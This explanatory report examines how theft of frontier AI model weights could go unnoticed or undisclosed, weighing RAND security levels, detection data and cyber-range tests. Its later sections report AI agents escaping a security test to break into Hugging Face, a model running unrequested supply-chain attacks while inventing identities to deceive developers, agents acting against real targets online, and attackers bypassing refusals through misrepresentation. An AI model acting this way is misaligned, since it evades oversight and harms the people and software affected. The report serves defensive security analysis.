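# Theft of closed frontier AI models: why it could stay secret, and how developers' interests differ from the public's

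## What model theft is and who would know about it

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer adjusts billions of these numbers little by little until the model produces useful outputs. Anyone who then has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Weight theft is the unauthorized copying of this file, by an outsider or a member of staff, when the developer meant to keep it private. The thefts of most concern would involve frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed such a theft, and much of the difficulty of the subject is in judging how strongly that suggests none has happened.

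### Why a copy is as good as the original

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a scale of how much access developers give to their models. At one end, outsiders cannot use the model at all. Further along, they can send it requests through an app or their own code, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. All of these models are closed. At the other end are open-weight models, which anyone may download.

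The developer of a closed model controls access to the weights, so it can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts. These measures, together with training the model to refuse harmful requests, make up the model's safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, revealed that people had used the model "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It could see this partly because Claude runs on a system that it oversees, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. The developer of a downloadable model can't see what people do with it on private hardware, and they can retrain it until it stops refusing. Someone who stole a closed model could also run it unobserved and retrain it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that the thief could then redistribute the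 model without its safeguards at scale.

A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original because it is the same string of numbers. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is in use, describes the weights as the developer's whole investment in compact, executable form, which a competitor could reuse, adapt or sell access to at negligible marginal cost. For a leading closed model, that investment runs to hundreds of millions of dollars. But running a frontier model takes expensive chips, and the thief gets no engineers and no later versions. The copy also becomes outdated. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that gap holds, a thief's advantage over people who download a free model would last about as long.

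Copying a model's weights also leaves the original in place, so the developer still has a working model and its customers notice nothing. The developer can learn of the theft only from a trace of the copying (such as an odd login or an unexpected data transfer), from an informer, or because the copy turns up somewhere. It cannot take the model back either. Bengio and colleagues say that when a developer deliberately releases weights, no one can recall every copy once people have downloaded them. The same is true of stolen weights that the thief has passed on. If the thief has not shared the file, police might in principle seize it, but they would struggle to prove that it was the only stolen copy.

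### Four things that are not weight theft

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI blamed the Chinese developer DeepSeek and people linked to its rival Moonshot AI for some of the unauthorized attempts to distill its models. The complaint was about answers and reasoning extracted through user accounts, not copied weights. A distiller gets only some of the original's abilities, after paying for a training run, and has to collect the training material through the developer's own service, so the developer has a record of the requests. A thief who has the weights gets the entire model and never needs to use the developer's service.

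Criminals also break into other people's accounts and use the models there, which security firms call LLMjacking. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total at some organizations, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The model stays on its server, and the account holder eventually sees the charges and can end the abuse by cancelling the stolen credentials. A thief who has copied the model file can run it without creating charges for the victim or relying on credentials that can be cancelled.

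Research secrets are the knowledge of how to build a model. In October 2026 US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom the Justice Department charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes earlier complaints from staff that anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Somebody who learns such details still has to find the chips and pay for the training. But a method may carry over to later models, so a secret could eventually be worth more than one set of weights.

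Last, weights can leak without a break-in if a developer gives them to a research partner or customer who then passes them on, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Once copies circulate, the danger to the public is the same as after a theft. The public learned of these two leaks because the files appeared online, but a thief could keep the files secret.

### The public record up to December 2026

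Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. The closest case since then was at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers but is not a frontier developer. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission, and it began notifying customers the next day. According to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), the first notice said that Fireworks had detected no unauthorized access to customers' models or datasets. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's 9 November announcement that, for a limited set of accounts, this breach had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". On 24 October, intruders had also entered its development machines through an outside cloud provider.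 Press accounts differ on which intrusion exposed the models. Claims Journal ties them to the first, while the Russian business outlet Инк lists model weights in its account of the second.

None of these accounts mentions a frontier model among the files, so the case does not overturn the earlier finding. It does show how long disclosure can take. Nearly five weeks passed between Fireworks' discovery of the intruder and the public statement that models were involved, even though Fireworks had brought in the security firm Palo Alto Networks to investigate.

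In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on the defences of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, security reviews place both companies at or below the third of five protection levels defined by the research organization RAND. This is evidence that a capable state could steal the weights of their models, but not that one has. In early December 2026, as a year earlier, there was no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights in public reporting.

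### How a theft could stay unknown

A theft enters that record only if somebody notices it, establishes that it happened and tells the public. Any of these three steps can fail.

In the simplest case, the developer never detects the copying. This case is also the hardest to study, because the public record looks the same as if no theft had happened.

A developer may also find out about a theft and tell no one. It has obvious motives, such as protecting its reputation and valuation and avoiding lawsuits, but the people who decide to stay silent may not feel they are concealing anything. Evidence of an intrusion is often incomplete. Investigators may establish that someone reached the machine that held the weights but be unable to show that the weights were taken. The company can then tell itself, perhaps correctly, that it has no theft to announce.

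The remaining possibility is that the developer tells an authority or a few partners in confidence. The Fireworks case shows on a small scale how some parties can learn of an incident before the public does. Greig reports that Notion, a software company that used Fireworks' services, heard of the incident from Fireworks on 2 November and learned on the 6th that intruders might have reached its customers' data. The fuller public notice came on the 9th. That gap lasted days, but it could last years if an intelligence agency takes an interest. There may be good reasons for the delay, since an announcement warns the thief about the investigation. Unlike silence, a confidential report can also help protect the public, because the agency that receives it can tell banks or hospitals to strengthen their defences without saying why.

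The thief can also choose whether to reveal the theft. A spy service that wants to use the model has good reason to keep quiet, because publicity would prompt the developer to fix the security flaw and might bring sanctions. A criminal group might sell copies privately, or demand money for not publishing the model, in which case the developer learns of the theft but the public does not. Someone who wants fame, or who believes that all models should be free, might post the file online, which would make the theft public within hours. Thefts revealed by the thief are therefore an unrepresentative sample, skewed towards thieves who wanted publicity.

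A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let q be the probability that a theft took place in some period, before one considers the lack of news, and let p be the probability that such a theft would have become public by now. If nothing has become public, and false confirmations are rare enough to ignore, the probability of a theft falls from q to

q(1 − p) / (1 − qp).

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model has been stolen (q = 20%). If she thinks thefts nearly always become public (p = 90%), the absence of any known theft should lower her estimate to about 2%. If she thinks p is 25%, her estimate should only fall to about 16%. Even without a conspiracy, p would be 25% if developers detected half of all thefts, half of the detected thefts became public, and thieves never talked. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for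 AI developers. But people who are reassured by the absence of known thefts and people who are not disagree largely about p.

### Who would want to know what

The developer would want to know which model the thief took, how the thief got in, and whether the thief is still in its systems. It would also like to learn this before anyone else does, so it can choose what to say.

Investors care whether the company still has its product to itself. *CloakLM* says that for many providers the trained model is the entire product. So far, investors have received information about the risk of theft. In its stock market listing documents, which became public in October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model to strengthen its protection against weight theft. The pause lasted more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over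 Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic also warned in the filing that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Shareholders therefore have reason to want good security but also to resent the delays it can cause.

Customers mostly worry about their own data and passwords. After the Fireworks breaches, Uber had to notify nearly 150,000 drivers that their personal details had been stolen, and an attacker used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension for Cursor, a coding tool, according to Инк. A thief who copied only a closed model's weights would not harm customers in a similar way, and the developer would have no loss of customer data to report to them.

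Governments care most about who the thief is. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a rival state with stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage. Governments can also help identify the thief, because they have classified intelligence on foreign hackers that, as Bengio and colleagues note, AI developers do not see. An intelligence service could therefore learn of a theft that the developer had missed, but the logs needed to confirm it would be on the developer's machines.

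The remaining parties are the potential targets of attacks using the stolen model, such as hospitals, banks, and the volunteers who maintain widely used software. They would want to know what the model can do, roughly who has it, and how long they have to repair their systems. They are the least able of all the parties to find out, because they have no contract with the developer and nobody can tell before an attack which of them to warn.

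Even after an attack, the victims might not learn that a stolen model was used. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and its co-founder suspected that a frontier developer's model was behind it. OpenAI confirmed this the following week, saying that an agent had escaped from one of its own security tests. TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* quotes Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said that no way of disclosing such events to affected parties existed and wanted developers and government evaluators to build one. OpenAI could examine its own test, but if the agent had run on stolen weights on a thief's hardware, the developer would have had no record of the attack.

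## Expert assessments of whether weights can be stolen unnoticed

There are no measured detection rates for AI developers, so the nearest substitute is the judgement of professionals who defend or attack comparable systems. RAND collected such judgements in 2024, and its five security levels have since become the usual way to describe how well a developer protects its weights.

### The RAND study of 2024

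For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), six people who did information security work for national security agencies, six prominent members of the security industry, and six independent AI experts or specialists in insider threats. RAND used these interviews and published reports to compile 38 routes an attacker might use to get closer to a model's weights, covering digital, physical and human weaknesses. It included a route if there was public evidence that somebody had used it, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge. It also included a few advanced routes because several experts said that states had used them but that the evidence was secret.

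The team then sorted attackers into five classes by their skill, money and staff. The experts rated how feasible each route was for each class, from 1 to 5, and debated the provisional scores in workshops. Many gave comments instead of numbers, so the final scores are a rough summary of opinion, not a calculated average. Eight routes were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. A company that prepares only for criminals could therefore leave all eight unguarded.

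These scores are for a victim with the security of an average technology company, and a route counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several obstacles remain. So a score of 5 doesn't mean that the attacker would probably succeed in stealing a frontier model.

RAND matched the five classes of attacker with five levels of security:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Agreement among the experts on what it requires |
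|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Broad |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Broad |
| SL3 | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Disputes over details |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations, of which the top countries can run more than 100 a year | Deep disagreement |
| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations to which they give top priority | Deep disagreement |

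Systems at RAND's first four security levels should "likely" stop the attackers they are designed for. RAND claims only that a system at the fifth level, SL5, could plausibly stop most of its intended attackers, and in 2024 it concluded that nobody could yet build one. It also judged that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not feasibly defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

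The experts hardly agreed on whether defenses could stop the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. This disagreement matters for undetected theft because spy services have the most reason of any thieves to keep a theft secret.

### Where developers stand now

Assessments published since then differ on whether developers have reached SL3. The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts every company below it. The 2026 article *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes frontier companies as broadly at SL3. The security reviews that the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below that level.

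Security may have improved between 2025 and 2026, but some of the difference between the assessments could come from how SL3 is defined. It covers both criminal gangs and a company's own staff, and the measures against the two only partly overlap. A developer that keeps gangs out but lets too many employees read the weights might pass with one assessor and fail with another. OpenAI employees have complained of lax internal security for years. None of these assessments puts a developer at SL4, so a leading state might be able to steal weights without making the theft a priority.

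Developers' own plans did not aim much higher, at least in 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, lists weight security as an element shared by 12 companies' policies. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that uses RAND's scale. That framework recommends SL2, which is not meant to stop even a criminal syndicate, for a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, although it acknowledges that well-resourced states might want such a model. It recommends SL4 only for models that can automate AI research, and adds that the whole field would have to adopt that level together. It cites harm to innovation as a reason against stricter security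 in other cases.

The most detailed plan for SL5 comes from a non-profit task force founded in March 2025. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, expertise years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer among the contributors. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Preparation has to start years earlier because it involves special buildings and chips with security features that don't exist yet.

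The draft SL5 standard isolates the network that holds the weights from the outside world and confines each store of weights to a single site, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the 2024 RAND study, says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. He proposes a national effort and estimates that it would take two to three years, with full-scale secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

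Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for a company that is close to automating AI research, which OpenAI expects to do by 2028. If that forecast is right, the protection would arrive at about the same time as the models that need it most, or later, even if it is finished on schedule.

### How victims learn of an intrusion

A security level describes the chance of stopping an attacker, but not whether the victim would notice one who gets through. There are some data on detection from other industries. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median dwell time, which is the time between an intruder's entry and the victim's discovery of it, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who gain access by getting hired by the victim.

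In 52% of all cases, the victim was the first to find evidence of the intrusion. In 34%, an outside organization told the victim, and in the other 14% the attackers did so themselves, typically to demand a ransom. A developer whose weights were stolen might receive neither kind of warning. A thief who wants to use the model in secret will not send a ransom note, and outsiders can only warn the developer if they come across some sign of the theft, such as a copy offered for sale.

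The dwell times probably make detection look faster than it is. The median of 122 days covers only espionage intrusions that were discovered, and nobody knows how long the undiscovered ones last. RAND wrote in 2024 that most advanced, long-running intrusions last for years before discovery, but the study it cites for this is about the lifespan of unknown software flaws, not the time intruders spend inside a network.

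Some intrusions last much longer. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, a Russian espionage group broke into more than 200 organizations, including Microsoft, several US government departments and the security firm FireEye. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo said the group had about 14 months of undetected access. Its victims know it copied a great deal, but the public still has no full account of what it took. Nevo attributed this partly to government secrecy and partly to companies playing down the damage.

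### Why "no evidence of theft" can mean little

Investigators depend on logs, the records that computers keep of who did what and when, to find out what an intruder copied. Companies commonly delete their logs after 90 days, often before anyone discovers the intrusion. In one group of espionage cases in 2025, Mandiant found that intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. With only 90 days of logs, an investigator who arrived on day 393 would have no record of anything copied in the first 303 days.

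Some intruders also erase logs or disguise the changes they make. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) adds that certain network devices store so little data, and support so few security tools, that investigators have little to examine. AI developers may well keep better records than the average company. On RAND's scale, a developer must log every sensitive use of the weights from SL2 up, but need not protect those logs in hardware until SL4. A company at SL3 could therefore have complete logs that a state attacker could alter.

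A company that says it found no evidence of theft may have checked a complete record of access to the weights and seen no copying, or it may have no such record. How strongly this statement counts against a theft depends on how likely a theft was to leave a trace that someone could still read. The company could make the statement more credible by saying how far back its logs go and whether an intruder could have tampered with them.

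Missing logs can sometimes lead to disclosure. Mandiant warns that a company that cannot establish what an intruder took may have to assume the worst and disclose it. That pressure is strongest where personal data may be involved, so it is weaker for model weights.

### The case that a silent theft would be hard

RAND itself gives the main reason to doubt that anyone could steal a frontier model unnoticed, which is the size of its weights. An engineer could memorize a model's design, but not terabytes of weights. RAND expected the weights to grow, and their size makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent.

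Hardly anyone needs a full copy either. Customers and most employees only need to send the model requests and read its answers, so a developer can keep the file on a few machines and watch those closely. At SL3, it would also have automatic alerts for unusual behaviour and decoys to expose intruders. At SL4, hardware would limit how fast data can leave. Most of Mandiant's clients have no single file this valuable and this large, and a developer that concentrates its monitoring on one could do much better than their averages. Victims in general are also getting better at detecting intrusions. They found the evidence before anyone else did in 43% of cases in 2024 and 52% in 2025.

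Some of RAND's experts considered limits on the flow of data extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and a serious nuisance for legitimate work. A commercial model also has to stay online for its customers, so the developer cannot protect it by keeping it offline.

The experts also disagreed about access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people who can read them falls to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic. To illustrate the danger, Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of 50 employees, each of whom the chief executive is 98% sure would never steal the weights. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one thief is nearly two-thirds. But the 98% is a supposition, and the result depends heavily on it. At 99.9%, the chance of at least one thief would be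 only about 5%.

The argument that a theft would be noticed is fairly convincing for criminals and for employees acting alone, who would have to move a huge file past alarms designed to detect such transfers. It is less convincing for states, because the measures that would do most to stop a state from copying the weights or covering its tracks, such as hardware limits on data flow and protected logs, belong to SL4. No published assessment rates a developer at that level.

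### How far to trust the experts

Many of the national security experts consulted for the RAND study said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The claim is hard to check because they gave no published list of cases, and it covers targets of every kind, of which AI companies are a small part. It also concerns disclosure more than detection, because an expert can know of a secret attack only if somebody detected it or the expert's own side carried it out. The claim is therefore evidence that governments and victims keep attacks secret, but only weak evidence of how many attacks go undetected.

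Some of the experts would also profit from more spending on security. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. Reviewers with no financial stake checked the paper for bias. Irregular co-founder Dan Lahav, one of the three authors, also co-wrote the 2024 RAND study, when the company was called Pattern Labs. Mandiant sells help responding to intrusions, so it could also benefit from alarming figures.

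The overlap between the authors may be a bigger problem than the money. Nevo is the first author of the RAND study, wrote the proposal for an SL5 programme and was a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*. Irregular staff also contributed to the draft SL5 standard. When these documents agree, they do so partly because the same people wrote them, so they aren't four independent opinions.

On the other hand, the AI companies have an interest in appearing secure, and their employees made up 14 of RAND's 32 experts. If the companies' security staff had considered the threat from states exaggerated, they could have said so, and some experts evidently did. Yet the companies' security leaders have since helped draft a standard for defending against attackers with a billion dollars to spend. This suggests that the worry extends beyond people with something to sell, though it doesn't prove that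 a theft would go unnoticed.

### What public silence is worth

The formula in the previous section used a single number for the chance that a theft becomes public. It helps to split this into two, because the evidence on detection differs from the evidence on disclosure. Let p now be the probability of a theft before one considers the lack of news, d the chance that the developer has detected such a theft by now, and q the chance that the public has heard of it if so. (The letters p and q had other meanings in the earlier formula.) Suppose also that the public can learn of a theft only after the developer detects it, and that there are no false alarms. If no theft has become public, the probability that one took place is

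p(1 − dq) / (1 − pdq).

Suppose p = 10%, d = 50% and q = 30%. Out of 1,000 developers, 100 have had their weights stolen, 50 of those have noticed, and 15 of the thefts they noticed have become public. The public has heard nothing about the other 985 developers, 85 of whom are victims. Hearing nothing about a developer therefore lowers the probability of a theft only from 10% to about 8.6%.

The starting probability of 10% is made up, and so are the values of d and q. The table shows how the answer depends on them:

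| Chance of detection (d) | Chance of disclosure once detected (q) | Probability of a theft, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 30% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 30% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 2.1% |

A lack of reported thefts is reassuring only if companies are likely both to detect thefts and to disclose them. The public would learn little from excellent monitoring if companies kept their findings secret, or from a strict duty to disclose if companies detected nothing.

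The developer is better placed to judge than the public. Of the 85 hidden thefts in the example, the victims know about 35 but not the other 50. A developer that has detected nothing can lower its estimate to 50 in 950, or about 5.3%. If it truthfully stated that it had found no theft, the public's estimate would also fall to 5.3%. Poor logs make such a statement less informative because they lower d.

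The lack of a confirmed case is also stronger evidence against theft by some thieves than by others. Suppose, again only for illustration, that criminals and states each account for half of the 10%, and that 80% of thefts by criminals would have become public by now but only 5% of thefts by states. The lack of a confirmed case then cuts the probability of a theft by criminals from 5% to about 1%. The probability of a theft by a state stays at almost 5%, which is very little reassurance for somebody who worries mainly about states.

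Finally, detection takes time. If the 122-day median for espionage applied to weight theft, half of the thefts that a developer would eventually notice would still be undiscovered four months after the intruder got in. Since a stolen copy becomes outdated, those four months could cover much of the period in which it is most useful. For a model released this autumn, the lack of news about a theft is still almost no evidence that none has happened.

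## Tests of what a stolen model could do for an attacker

The harm from a theft depends on what the thief can do with the stolen model that paying customers and people who download free models cannot. No theft of a frontier model has come to light, so nobody can study how thieves have used one. The nearest evidence is tests in which government institutes, security firms and developers had frontier models attack simulated networks or real software. The testers often switched off the safeguards, so the models ran in much the same condition as a thief's copy would.

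### What a thief gains over a customer

A customer of a closed model is subject to the developer's monitoring, account bans and filters (called classifiers), and the developer can be stricter with some customers than with others. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a programme that gives vetted security teams more help with cyber work.

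Someone who runs a stolen copy on private machines faces none of these controls. They can try a forbidden task thousands of times without anyone noticing, and nobody can cut them off halfway through an attack. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

Experience with open-weight models suggests that refusal training would not delay a thief for long. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone who has the weights can often reverse this training easily. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that retraining a model to change its behaviour takes little money or effort, and that even well-meaning users sometimes weaken its safeguards by accident. A closed model's refusals may be harder to undo, but a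 thief can keep trying until one attempt works.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to take over. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model was the first to finish it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of that model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) summarizes the results AISI published in December for a harder range, Zero Energy.

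| Range | Model | Runs in which the model reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
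| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes on The Last Ones could be luck. But the newer Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, which the early version had not solved. Epoch AI, a research organization, likewise describes the early version as very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the later one as much stronger. A thief's gain therefore depends on which version they copy. Someone who copied the early version would soon have been well behind Anthropic's partners, who received the later one.

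The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are easy targets. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

Zero Energy is closer to a well-run company. It imitates a commercial business that does sensitive research, with strict controls on administrators' accounts and automated protection on its computers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models began without login details and had to find their own way to administrator control of the research systems, because AISI planted no route. AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in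 five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so these results apply more to a thief than to a customer. Real networks still differ from the range in important ways. Zero Energy was small and had no real users, no cloud services and no security team watching it. Its software lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

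In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI on what still separates such a result from a real attack. A real attacker must deal with the developer's safeguards and monitoring, get into the target's network, and avoid or outpace its defenders. Stealing the weights removes only the developer's safeguards and monitoring, so a thief attacking a hospital would still have to get into its network and past its security staff.

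Many organizations have no such staff, however. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also noted the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. A thief would gain most from having the model without its safeguards when attacking networks like these.

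### Dangers that the ranges do not measure

A flaw in widely used software can endanger far more people than a break-in at one company. The security testing firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real programs. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found a flaw in a common browser and wrote working code to exploit it. Irregular had switched off the part of the browser that confines such damage, so this flaw alone would not give an attacker full control of a normally configured browser. OpenAI says Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during one of the company's own tests.

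OpenAI is reporting those two flaws to the software's maintainers, but a thief would keep them secret. An unknown flaw stays useful to an attacker until somebody fixes it, so flaws found with a stolen model could stay useful for longer than the model itself.

The thief might also lose control of the copy. In another AISI simulation, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets that its instructions had not included. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model, with its cyber classifiers off, invented identities to deceive developers and inserted harmful code into software that others rely on. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its attempts, but Astra succeeded in 29.2%. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them.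 The percentages also measure how often the model attacked without being asked, so they don't measure how often it would succeed for a thief who ordered an attack.

In 10 of 122 runs of a separate test, AI agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the live internet, rather than in a simulation. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but a thief who left a copy running might not notice such an attack, or might not care.

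Experts have less evidence about biological and chemical weapons, because a simulation can't show whether a group would succeed at the laboratory work. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These are a developer's opinions about its own product. Still, the well-resourced groups it describes are also the ones most able to steal weights.

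### An espionage campaign that the developer could see

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organizations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, although the model sometimes invented results. The attackers got past its refusal training by misrepresenting their purpose. Anthropic's monitoring detected the activity in September, too late to prevent every break-in. The company spent about ten days tracing the activity and closing accounts, and then alerted the affected organizations and the authorities.

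Anthropic could respond that way because the attackers were using its servers. If they had run a stolen copy, Anthropic would have had no accounts to close and no way to know whom to warn. The targets would have had to discover the intrusions themselves. The public would also know less about how attackers use AI, since Bengio and colleagues trace the evidence on state-linked groups to AI companies' security analyses. They list the growth of that evidence among the main developments since their previous report.

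The campaign is also weak evidence that this group had no stolen frontier model in September 2025, because a group with one would have had less reason to work where Anthropic could watch. But accounts are cheap, and a spy service might save a stolen model for its most important targets.

### How long a thief stays ahead

An attacker can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards without stealing anything. A theft therefore adds danger only if the stolen model can do things that the best open-weight model can't, and only until open-weight models catch up.

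Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months in general ability. AISI compared the cyber ability of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested by July 2026, with that of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the longer cyber ranges, it only matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier, although AISI trusts this comparison less because it has few ranges. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

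A gap of a few months now means a larger difference in ability than it used to. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its previous estimate of 8 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Some differences are larger still. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, released later the same year, solved it in every run it finished.

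These lags start from the day a closed model is released, so a thief who copies an unreleased model gets extra time. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level on its risk scale, in its unfinished model Astra. It began releasing the model on 3 September. A thief who copied Astra on the day of the announcement would have had it for almost four weeks before OpenAI's customers did, and defenders outside the company would have had little chance to use the model to find their own weaknesses first.

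The table shows how the timing of a theft changes the thief's lead if an open-weight equivalent appears four to seven months after release. The last column assumes the developer takes four months to notice the copying, about the median time Mandiant found for discovering espionage intrusions.

| When the thief copies the model | Months until anyone can download an equivalent | Months left when the developer notices |
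|---|---|---|
| Two months before release | 6 to 9 | 2 to 5 |
| On the day of release | 4 to 7 | 0 to 3 |
| Three months after release | 1 to 4 | 0 |

All of this assumes that other companies will keep publishing models of that strength. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027. AISI is more cautious, warning that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Policy could also lengthen the gap. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish a model's weights only if there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. If developers followed that advice, the most dangerous abilities would stay in closed models longer, and a stolen copy would keep its value longer.

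### Running the copy

A thief also needs enough chips to run the model. Suppose its weights fill two terabytes, and each AI chip holds 200 gigabytes and rents for $5 an hour. Ten chips would hold the weights, and a working system might need 16. On these assumptions, renting 16 chips for 15.4 hours, the median time that GPT-6.2 Astra took on Zero Energy, would cost about $1,200. A thief without the developer's software and engineers would probably run the model more slowly, but even at ten times that cost, a well-funded criminal group could afford several attacks.

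Few organizations other than states and large technology companies have enough chips to run thousands of attacks at once. Computing power therefore limits the scale of the harm more than it limits who can cause harm. A thief who rents the chips also leaves records with the company that owns them.

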